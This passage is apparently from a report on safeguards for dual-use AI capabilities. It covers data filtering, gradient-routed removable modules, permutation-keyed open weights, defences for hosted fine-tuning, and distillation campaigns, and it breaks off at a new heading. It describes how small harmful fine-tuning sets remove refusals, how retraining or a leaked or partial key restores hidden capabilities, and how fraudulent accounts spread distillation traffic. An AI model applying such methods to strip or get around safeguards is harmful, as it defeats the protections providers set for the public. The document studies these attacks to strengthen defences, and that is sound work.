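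A developer can compensate for an imperfect classifier by lowering its threshold and removing anything doubtful. This works because the classifier still removes a larger share of the unwanted text than of the useful text, and a big enough model can learn most of what it needs from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters improved the balance between removing the unwanted capability and keeping useful ones as models grew, but also made the models somewhat worse at everything. The largest model in this part of their work had only 521 million weights, so a developer of a leading model would be extrapolating a long way.

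### Answers that the user or a search engine supplies

A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous fact given in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering largely stopped this, but none of the defences worked when the testers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

One reply is that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is true of a simple fact but less convincing for a difficult protocol, where a novice needs someone to explain the steps and notice his mistakes. A provider that keeps its weights has a stronger reply, because it also controls the search tool and can screen what the tool returns. It could even make use of the weakness by connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users, as O'Brien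 and colleagues suggest. The vaccine researcher would then get her answers from the public model, and the provider could end her access to the database without retraining the model.

Rathi and Radford add that a model without background knowledge would have to reason at greater length about a dangerous question, which would give the provider's filters more text to examine. The argument is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

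### Skills that grow out of general ability

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well on general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any text. Exploit writing seems to fall in between. Finder's developer could remove published exploits and attack manuals from the training data, but Finder would still learn how programs work, how they fail and how to test a guess by running code, and it might work out how to write exploits from that.

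Casper and colleagues leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Maiwald and colleagues found a limited case of this. When they trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so the filter still made a difference.

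Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removed subjects, but they measured how well the models predicted research papers on it. A model can predict such papers poorly and still find a flaw in a program. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't help either, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into independent facts. This objection has no good answer yet. For cyber capabilities, a provider has to rely mainly on filters and verified access, and can treat whatever data filtering removes as additional protection.

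### One training run for each version

Filtering produces one capability profile per training run. Roland and colleagues compared five profiles: a general model and four versions that each knew one additional subject. Making them by filtering took five runs. Offering customers any combination of the four subjects would take 2⁴ = 16 runs. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so few developers would pay for even a second run.

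The usual proposal is to train one filtered model and then teach copies of it the missing subjects. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently, so a provider with two tiers would pay for one long training run and one short one. But anyone else who has the weights and the same material may be able to add it back just as efficiently, so the plan suits a provider that keeps its weights private. Each copy also needs its own servers, as Roland and colleagues point out, and the servers for a version used by a few hundred virologists would be idle most of the time. They propose a single model with removable parts, which needs only one training run however many profiles the provider offers.

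## Building one model whose capabilities can be switched off

Researchers have trained small models with removable parts, which would let a provider switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Another group has tried to publish all of a model's weights while making some of its capabilities usable only with a secret key.

### Choosing where a model learns

When a model trains on a passage, the training software compares the model's predictions with the actual text and calculates the gradient, a set of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Any passage can change any weight, so what the model learns about viruses ends up scattered through the network, and nobody can say which weights to delete to remove it.

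Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed confining this learning to chosen places. The developer sets a mask for each kind of text and each part of the network. For a single weight, the effect is roughly:

change in the weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 leaves training unchanged, while a mask of 0 prevents that kind of text from changing the weight, although the model still uses the weight to make its prediction.

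In one experiment, researchers added extra neurons (small computing units) to a model with 28 million weights and trained it on children's stories. Training on stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland mainly changed the new neurons. The researchers then deleted these neurons and repaired the damage with a little more training on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the model's knowledge of forests better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

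Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once part of the network specializes in a subject, training on related text tends to change that part too, even if the text is unlabeled. In a larger model, they confined learning about the word "California" to one number in the model's internal representation of text. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same number, although they had not routed those words.

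*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of the weights directly, whereas the earlier method masked signals passing between layers. The newer method does less damage to the rest of the model. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their method gave a better balance between losing biology and keeping everything else than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Unlabeled biology text still changed mainly the weights set aside for biology.

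### Core and auxiliary modules

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), handles several subjects in one model. Each layer of a language model normally contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small auxiliary module beside it for each restricted subject. In a model with 800 million weights, each module was a tenth as wide as the core and had about 49 million weights across all layers.

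The layer adds up the outputs of the core and of every active module:

output = core(input) + m₁ × virology(input) + m₂ × cybersecurity(input) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the developer's labels, not the model, determine which modules are on. Afterwards, the provider chooses which modules to turn on for each customer.

The label on a batch of training text also determines which weights it can change. These were the rules for the 800-million-weight model:

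| Training text | Active during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, and in 20% of batches one random module | Everything active |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core and other shared weights half the time |

The same rules apply to the other restricted subjects. Turning on random modules during general training teaches the model to handle ordinary text whichever modules a customer has. After training, the provider removes virology by setting that module's m to 0 or deleting the module from the file. A jailbreak can't turn the module back on, because the text of a request doesn't affect m.

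Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version, in which virology text never changes the general weights. In the 800-million-weight model, virology text could change them half the time, so some virology knowledge could end up in the general weights, where switching off the module doesn't remove it. Roland and colleagues accepted this because complete separation has a drawback, which they measured with a score called the compute ratio.

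### The compute ratio

The score compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. For each subject, the researchers record how the baseline's loss falls during training. They then find the point at which the baseline had the same loss as the finished model they are testing:

compute ratio = (baseline steps to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (baseline steps to reach its own final loss)

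Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and that its loss on virology papers after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.12). Its final loss is then about 3.05. A GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 3.24.

- Baseline steps to reach 3.24: (10 ÷ 3.24)^(1 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 12,000
- Compute ratio: 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.6

The losses differ by only 6%, but the baseline needed the last 40% of its training to make up that difference.

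Even a filtered model scores well above zero, because much of any paper is ordinary English, which a model can predict without having read about viruses. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology, and the filtered model's score is the one to compare it with.

The ratio also depends on the size of the baseline. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even when their ratios are lower. A provider would still have to test its public model on virology directly to know whether it was safe to offer.

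### A first test on children's stories

The researchers first tried GRAM on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, using a 26-million-weight model with modules for four of the topics. They compared it with five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four with one of those topics each. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject.

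Another comparison used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model while the model's own weights stay frozen. The finished model had learned only from the 44 general topics, and each adapter added one of the four missing topics.

| Average compute ratio | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA adapters | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
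| Restricted topic, switched on | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Restricted topics, switched off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Switched off, after a little retraining | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every row of the table, using one model instead of five. MaxEnt worked fairly well at first, but retraining undid nearly all of its effect. The adapters removed the most capability but also made the model worse at everything else.

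The change is easy to see in the stories. Given an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

In this small model, separating the restricted topics more completely also lowered scores on general topics. When text on restricted topics never changed the core, the switched-off topics scored 0.69 and the general topics 0.90. When that text always changed the core, those scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer has to choose a point between these extremes, and a provider worried about virology would presumably accept a slightly worse model to remove more of its virology knowledge.

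### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used the 800-million-weight model. Its core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The restricted data was about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues included the general papers in the core data so that a model without the virology module would still learn what a scientific paper looks like.

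GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on both the general data and the restricted subjects, whether the modules for those subjects were on or off. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with that module on. The researchers then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes through the same text. GRAM resisted relearning the subjects about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost.

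GRAM produced all five capability profiles in one training run instead of five, and the researchers adjusted the run's length so that its total computing matched the baseline's. This took a fifth of the computing that separate runs would need, and it would take a sixteenth for a provider that wanted every combination of the four subjects. The provider also has to store only about 1 billion weights instead of 4 billion.

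But the LoRA adapters did about as well in this test and cost no more to train. The saving is therefore a reason to choose either method over separate filtered models, but not to choose GRAM over adapters. Adapters fit more easily into existing practice, since developers can train a filtered model first and add the restricted subjects later.

Roland and colleagues think the test favoured adapters because each had little to learn and went through its data only once. GRAM also did better when a customer needed several subjects. With all four modules on, its virology score stayed the same, but turning on all four adapters made the model worse at every subject. The researchers can't yet fully explain the difference. It doesn't seem to come from the shape of the added parts, since a smaller model trained with GRAM's rules did equally well with adapters in place of modules.

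A provider can also turn a module partly on by setting its m between 0 and 1. As m increases, the score for the subject rises smoothly while the score for general text hardly changes. This might suit a customer who needs some virology but not all of it. But the experiment measured only the average loss, so it doesn't show which knowledge returns first, and a provider couldn't assume that a partly enabled module withholds the dangerous knowledge.

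Switching a module off protects against users who can only query the model, but not against someone who steals the complete weights file, because the thief can switch the module back on. If the provider publishes the weights, it has to delete the modules first.

### When labels are missing

Filtering, GRAM and adapters all depend on labels, and a developer can't label every document correctly. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. For filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from any virology in it. For GRAM, they trained on the unlabelled text with every module active and able to change.

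| Half the labels missing | Restricted subjects, switched off | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | 0.99 or slightly less |

GRAM removed far more knowledge of the restricted subjects but lost a little general performance. Absorption probably explains the better removal, because a module that has already learned virology from labelled papers would also learn most from the unlabelled ones.

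This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but the test was easier than real data would be. Labels were missing from half of every portion of the data, regardless of topic. A real classifier makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. It might recognize nearly every paper about a famous virus but miss most discussions of laboratory technique. The module would then see few labelled examples of technique and might absorb less of it. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

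### Larger models

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, each time keeping virology and switching off the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, so their gap on the removed subjects also widened as the models grew. Retraining recovered less of those subjects in the larger models. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights unreliable.

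Anthropic presents the resistance to retraining as a sign that getting around the method becomes relatively more expensive for larger models. Part of the trend comes from the design of the test. The retraining always used about half a million tokens per subject, while the original training data grew with the model. That amount was equal to about 22% of the text the smallest model had originally seen on each restricted subject, and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker could use more than half a million tokens.

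O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens, several hundred times as many. Nobody has tested GRAM against that much retraining. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of a removed subject even from a filtered model, and there is no reason to expect GRAM to do better.

### A secret arrangement of the weights

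GRAM's modules can control access only while the provider keeps them private. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, tried to hide a capability in weights that anyone can download. As downloaded, their Tiered Language Model works as an ordinary public model. An authorized user also gets a key, which lists pairs of parts in the network to swap. After the swaps, the same weights form a model with additional capabilities.

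The key moves about 5% of the weights without changing their values. In a model with 180 million weights, it swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. The two members of each pair are in different layers.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. Applying random swaps to 5% of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. The weights have to work in both arrangements from the start, so training has two stages.

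In joint pretraining, the developer runs public text through both arrangements of the weights. The developer updates the movable 5% of the weights using only the keyed model's errors, and the other 95% using both models' errors equally. Since the public model's errors never adjust the movable weights, the public model comes to rely on the other 95%.

In private fine-tuning, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on the restricted data in their keyed positions. The public model contains these weights too, in other positions, so changing them could affect it. The training therefore lowers this total:

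total loss = (keyed model's loss on restricted data) + β × (change in the public model's predictions on public text)

The number β sets how strongly training protects the public model. El Feghali and colleagues mostly set it to 0.1. A higher value keeps the public model closer to its original behaviour but makes the keyed model less able to learn the restricted data.

### What the two arrangements learned

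The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights on English text. They then taught the keyed version of the larger model Spanish, using 4 billion tokens. The keyed version's Spanish improved steadily, the public version's did not, and neither got noticeably worse at English. In a three-tier version of the smaller model, each key gave access to one more language than the last, and learning the later languages didn't erase the earlier ones.

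They also trained the keyed version of the larger model to follow instructions. Its win rate, as judged by another model, rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public version's fell to about 15%.

The third test checked whether the key could hide individual facts. The researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the keyed version of the smaller model on their biographies. The keyed version learned to recall all 400 perfectly, while the public version recalled none.

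Running all the text through both arrangements roughly doubled the computing needed for pretraining in these experiments. In a separate series with the smaller model, the researchers ran the keyed arrangement only at every twentieth step. This cut the extra computing to about 5%, and the keyed model learned Spanish almost as well. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both figures carried over to a developer's own training run, a public model of the same quality would take about 11% more computing, much less than a second training run.

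### Why the key is not encryption

El Feghali and colleagues tried to extract the biographies without the key by training the public model on half of them and asking for the other half. After 100 passes through the training data, the model recalled none of the remaining 200, the same result as for a model that had never contained them. In contrast, when Deeb and Roger ran a similar test on models that had undergone unlearning, the models regained most of the facts from their original training.

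The comparison makes the key look somewhat better than it is, because the model learned the biographies through recent fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger had much less success recovering facts learned that way. El Feghali and colleagues didn't try this attack on the Spanish or instruction-following models, whose abilities may be easier to recover than unrelated facts about invented people.

They also tested what an attacker could do with part of the key. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, from 5% to 100%, with 100 subsets of each size. The model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, and then its accuracy rose steeply.

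An attacker who knows nothing about the key can't try every possibility. If a network has N interchangeable parts and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is:

N! ÷ ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

With only 6 parts and 2 swaps, there are 720 ÷ (2 × 4 × 2) = 45 possible keys. The 180-million-weight model has about 2^48,000 possible keys, so specifying one takes about 48,000 bits.

But a code with many keys can still be easy to break. A simple letter-substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve it in newspaper puzzles because the coded message keeps the letter patterns of ordinary language. Cryptographers trust standard encryption because experts have looked for such shortcuts for decades without finding a practical one.

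The permutation key has had no comparable scrutiny, and the training leaves a pattern in the weights. Given the size of the key, a simple detector identified many of the movable parts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of the parts it found, was about 54%. The detector didn't reveal which parts swap with which, and the partial-key test suggests that an attacker would need nearly all the pairs. Still, El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and they didn't test attackers who combine several kinds of evidence or have a lot of computing power.

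The partial-key test also measured only whether the model could recall facts, so a nearly correct key may still have other effects that an attacker could notice. This evidence is too weak to justify publishing weights that contain a dangerous capability, since the provider couldn't take them back after someone found a shortcut.

### A leaked key

The attacker may not have to break the key if an authorized user shares it. In its most compact form, the key for the smaller model would be about 6 kilobytes, little more than a page or two of text. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could use the shared key, and the provider couldn't change their copies. The provider could publish a new model with a different key, but the old key would still work on the old model.

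The provider can't withdraw access from a single customer either. Every customer in a tier needs the same key, because only one arrangement of the weights has the restricted capability. For the same reason, the provider can't tell from a leaked key who leaked it.

A provider could avoid handing out keys by running the keyed model on its own servers, where it could check its users and close their accounts. But the published weights would still contain the restricted capability, protected only by the difficulty of finding the key. Since the provider would be hosting the capability anyway, it might as well leave it out of the weights it publishes.

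### Passwords and separate adapters

Before permutation keys, researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model, or to refuse, unless the prompt contained a password. El Feghali and colleagues point out that the full capability stays in the ordinary weights, and that earlier work restored it without the password using only a small number of demonstrations.

A provider that keeps the weights could stop customers from retraining the model in this way. But it could also check which account sent the request, so a password would add little.

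Adapters keep the restricted knowledge in separate weights. El Feghali and colleagues describe AdapterSwap, a system that has one LoRA adapter for each body of data and answers each request using only the adapters that the user may access.

| Method | What opens the capability | What the public weights contain | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | A secret phrase | The full capability, which retraining can bring back | The phrase works on every copy |
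| Permutation key | A list of swaps | The full capability, out of order | The key works on every copy |
| Adapter or GRAM module | Extra weights | Little or nothing of the capability, if the provider withholds them | The extra weights work on every matching copy |

El Feghali and colleagues prefer keys to adapters partly because adapters are larger and harder to serve. They estimate that a 100-billion-weight model would need a 1.9-gigabyte adapter or a key of about 266 kilobytes. This size difference matters little to a customer who can already run a model that large. The difficulty of serving adapters is a better reason to prefer keys, because a provider with many adapters has to load and schedule them for different customers.

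They also object that withholding the adapters goes against the spirit of open science, since outsiders can't study them. But the provider has good reason to withhold an adapter for a dangerous capability. If the adapter never leaves the provider's servers, attackers can't find it in the published weights, and the provider can still revoke a customer's access. On present evidence, withholding the adapter is safer than relying on a key, although a key might be good enough for something less dangerous, such as a licensed collection of reference works.

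### From small models to a product

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights and the largest Tiered Language Model had 650 million, so nobody has tested either method at the scale of a leading model. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, hasn't applied it to any of its Claude products and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using it in production would take considerable work. GRAM's results also depend on details of the software. In a 200-million-weight model, changing how the software combined different kinds of data in each update raised GRAM's score on the switched-on subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. The same change improved an ordinary model by less.

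A commercial model also goes through further training to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. If the training examples included questions about viruses and training could change the core, some virology might move into the core. If the developer left those questions out, the model might answer them badly for customers who are allowed to ask them. El Feghali and colleagues taught a keyed model to follow instructions, but in their model, following instructions was the restricted capability.

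Neither group tested a dangerous capability directly. GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts scientific papers and code, and the keyed models learned languages, instruction-following and invented biographies. These are sensible substitutes for a first experiment with small models, which can't do much that is dangerous. But as with filtering, a model that predicts papers poorly might still give a novice useful help.

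Anthropic warns that certain dual-use skills might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Exploit writing is an obvious candidate, for the same reason that it is hard to filter out. To find out how much of the skill a security module held, Finder's developer would have to switch the module off and ask the model to exploit flaws it had never seen.

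## Controlling what customers can train

Customers who can train a model may be able to undo whatever its developer built into the weights, whether a tendency to refuse or a gap in knowledge. Hosted fine-tuning keeps this training on the provider's servers, so the provider can check the data beforehand and the tuned model afterwards.

### From upload to tuned model

Suppose the security firm wants Finder to write reports in the firm's style. It uploads 1,000 examples, each with a piece of code and the report the firm wrote about it. The provider screens the file, for example with a classifier, and may drop some examples or reject the whole job. If it accepts the job, it uses supervised fine-tuning to train Finder to write similar reports, often by adding a LoRA adapter. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the firm instead supplies a way of scoring answers, and training makes high-scoring answers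 more likely.

Before the firm can use the tuned model, the provider can send it a set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. OpenAI seems to do something like this, because error messages that customers received in early 2026 mention an evaluation of refusals. If the model passes, the provider runs it on its own servers and the firm sends it requests.

The provider's filters can stay in place around the tuned model, but the training may weaken other protections.

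| Protection | What tuning can do to it |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weaken it, because the tendency to refuse depends on the weights |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Nothing, because they are different models |
| A probe that reads the model's activations | Possibly make it less accurate, because tuning changes the activations |
| Account review | Nothing |
| Knowledge left out of the original training | Add it, if the customer's data contains it |

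Customer tuning poses the greatest risk to providers that rely mainly on refusal training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused nearly all advanced security requests even without its cyber filters. If tuning weakened the refusals in a copy of such a model, the filters would have to stop many requests that the original model would refuse.

### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) drew attention to this risk. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and the training cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI. The examples didn't cover the tasks the models then helped with, such as writing malware, so the tuning seems to have exposed abilities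 the models already had. The researchers summarized the paper in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

Two further experiments showed the limits of screening. In one, training on 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag also produced a model that answered a broad range of harmful requests. The other showed that a customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Training on popular, entirely harmless datasets still made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller.

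The brief concludes that if a closed model's provider offers a tuning service, customers can get around the model's safeguards as easily and cheaply as they could with an open model. This is true of removing the model's refusals, but the provider can still filter the tuned copy's answers or delete the copy.

### Repairing refusals after tuning

Researchers have since developed many defences for tuning services. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with six others. They tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using 1,000 training examples. Up to 20% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Without a defence, the share of unsafe answers in their safety tests rose from 1.6% with no harmful examples to 20.9% when 20% of the examples were harmful. Accuracy on film reviews hardly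 changed, so someone who tested only the customer's task would have missed the rise in unsafe answers.

These are the averages over five shares of harmful examples, from 0% to 20%:

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.5% | 92.4% |
| Lisa | Alternates the customer's task with safety training | 1.7% | 74.2% |
| STAR-DSS | Changes the training goal to favour safe answers | 1.5% | 85.5% |
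| BDS | Scores the training data for safety | 1.7% | 91.8% |
| Antidote | Removes harmful weights after tuning | 1.5% | 84.9% |
| Panacea | Disturbs the weights after tuning | 5.2% | 89.3% |
| One-shot FT | Briefly retrains the model to refuse | 4.1% | 90.6% |
| SLDR | Repairs two layers, and uses the repair only for suspicious requests | 0.1% | 92.3% |

To choose the two layers, Zhang and colleagues take the model as it was before the customer's training, and slightly strengthen or weaken one layer at a time. They count how often it then refuses harmless requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill time. Each layer gets a score:

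sensitivity = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) ÷ size of the change

A layer with a high positive score promotes refusal, and one with a negative score suppresses it. After the customer trains the model, the researchers train a small adapter on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers.

The system compares the model's internal representation of each request with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. It turns the adapter on only if the request is closer to the harmful examples. A film review therefore goes to the tuned model without the adapter, and the customer loses almost no accuracy.

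The share of unsafe answers stayed near zero even when 90% of the training examples were harmful. But film reviews look nothing like requests for a weapon, so the system could easily tell them apart. The security firm's ordinary requests look much like the criminal group's, so Finder might turn the adapter on for most of the firm's work, which would undo the benefit of tuning. The repair examples also came from an extended version of the collection that supplied the harmful training examples, and they might be less similar to a real attacker's data.

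A defence's effect on accuracy also varies with the model and the task. STAR-DSS lowered accuracy on film reviews by only 1.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5, but by 34 points in a Mistral model. Lisa did badly on film reviews but raised accuracy on school mathematics from 72.1% to 76.7%. A provider would have to test a defence on each model it offers, using tasks like those its customers bring.

### What customers can tune in late 2026

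OpenAI gives customers fewer options for training its models than it did a year ago. The company opened its self-serve tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and wrote in 2024 that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The service is now closing in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a schedule of products it is retiring. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped letting organizations start tuning if they had never tuned a model before. On July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027.

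Customers also have few models to choose from. According to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a discussion among customers, OpenAI's service offered supervised tuning only for GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, which leaves only supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

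The closure doesn't appear to be a safety measure. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason, and the software company Tessl attributes the decision to stronger new models, which need less tuning. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. One customer complained that the money spent on tuning would then be wasted.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, recorded what Anthropic and Google offered in November 2025. That information is a year old, so customers should check that it is still current.

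| Provider | Models that customers can tune | Method | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for recently active customers until January 6, 2027 | Supervised | Use of the tuned model on OpenAI's servers |
| Anthropic (November 2025) | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock | Supervised | Use of the tuned model through Bedrock |
| Google (November 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Flash models, through its cloud service Vertex AI | Supervised | Use of the tuned model through Vertex AI |
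| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | Open-weight models from several companies, and its own Inkling | The customer's own training code, including reinforcement learning | A tuned adapter for a model whose weights are public |

Of the three large companies, only Google let customers train its leading model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic offered only an old, small model for training, and OpenAI didn't offer GPT-5.

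Tinker is the main product of a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes it as a managed service that began as a closed beta. Tinker runs the training on its own chips and uses LoRA so that several customers can share them. dsebastien's technical notes (2026) list available models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as Qwen models with up to 397 billion weights. Customers write the code that loads the data and determines how the model learns from it. This control is valuable to researchers, but it probably makes screening harder than when a customer uploads one finished file.

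Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that anyone could download its weights or tune it on Tinker. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also applies to modified versions, but the company can't see whether people who have the weights comply. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* are stricter about models whose weights it hasn't released, and forbid customers to tune those models or obtain their weights.

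### Which training to allow

The simplest protection is to not offer the strongest models for tuning. The provider then has no tuned copies to test, and nobody can use its service to weaken those models' refusals. Many businesses would lose little, because they can get similar results by giving the model instructions and documents with each request. Researchers who study how training changes a model would lose much more, as would a company that needs a very consistent format across millions of answers. Some of these customers will tune an open-weight model instead, and the provider will no longer see what they do.

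A provider could also reserve tuning for verified customers. Finder's provider has already checked the security firm, so it could let the firm tune a model that it wouldn't let the novice tune. But verification doesn't prevent accidental damage from harmless data. It also shuts out students and small companies unless the provider makes exceptions, which attackers may exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often went through the company's programs for education, security research and startups.

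Screening the training data lets more people use the service and stops openly harmful examples with little effort. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, BDS preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on the customer's task. But a screen might remove the examples the security firm most wants the model to learn from, because its old reports contain exploits. The firm would also have to let the provider examine its clients' confidential code.

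A provider can limit the training itself, for example by capping the number of examples or adding examples of refusals to every customer's training data. Allowing customers to train only adapters isn't enough, because the undefended model that gave 20.9% unsafe answers had been tuned with LoRA, an adapter method. Such limits hardly affect a business that wants a model to write in its house style, but they rule out much of the research that Tinker makes possible.

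Retesting a tuned model can catch damage from any cause if the test is large enough. If the model answers 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 such requests would find no failures about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 300 would find none about 5% of the time. The provider could run these tests automatically, so the main drawbacks would be some extra computing and a delay for the customer. The provider should also test the original model to see how much the tuning changed.

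Screening and retesting together seem a reasonable minimum for most customers. The provider can also ask what the customer needs the model to do. If the security firm only wants to teach a model its reporting style, it can tune a weaker model that can't write exploits and keep using Finder for the rest of its work.

### Training a different model on the answers

Even if a provider offers no tuning, a user with only inference access can distill its model (the teacher) by training another model (the student) on its answers.

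Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Thinking Machines used data from other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. The dispute is about people who distill a closed model against its provider's terms and leave out its safeguards.

If a filter blocks exploits, the criminal group can copy less from Finder. But OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) that a student model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also help in attacks.

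### The campaigns that developers disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought skills in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

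OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes attempts to obtain protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes while working towards an answer and that the provider hides from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July, and related activity from over 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded.

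A cap on requests per account does little when a campaign is spread across many accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. In another case, which Anthropic described in September, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop most ordinary customers. The provider has to link the accounts through shared payment methods, similar wording or coordinated timing.

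### Countermeasures and their costs

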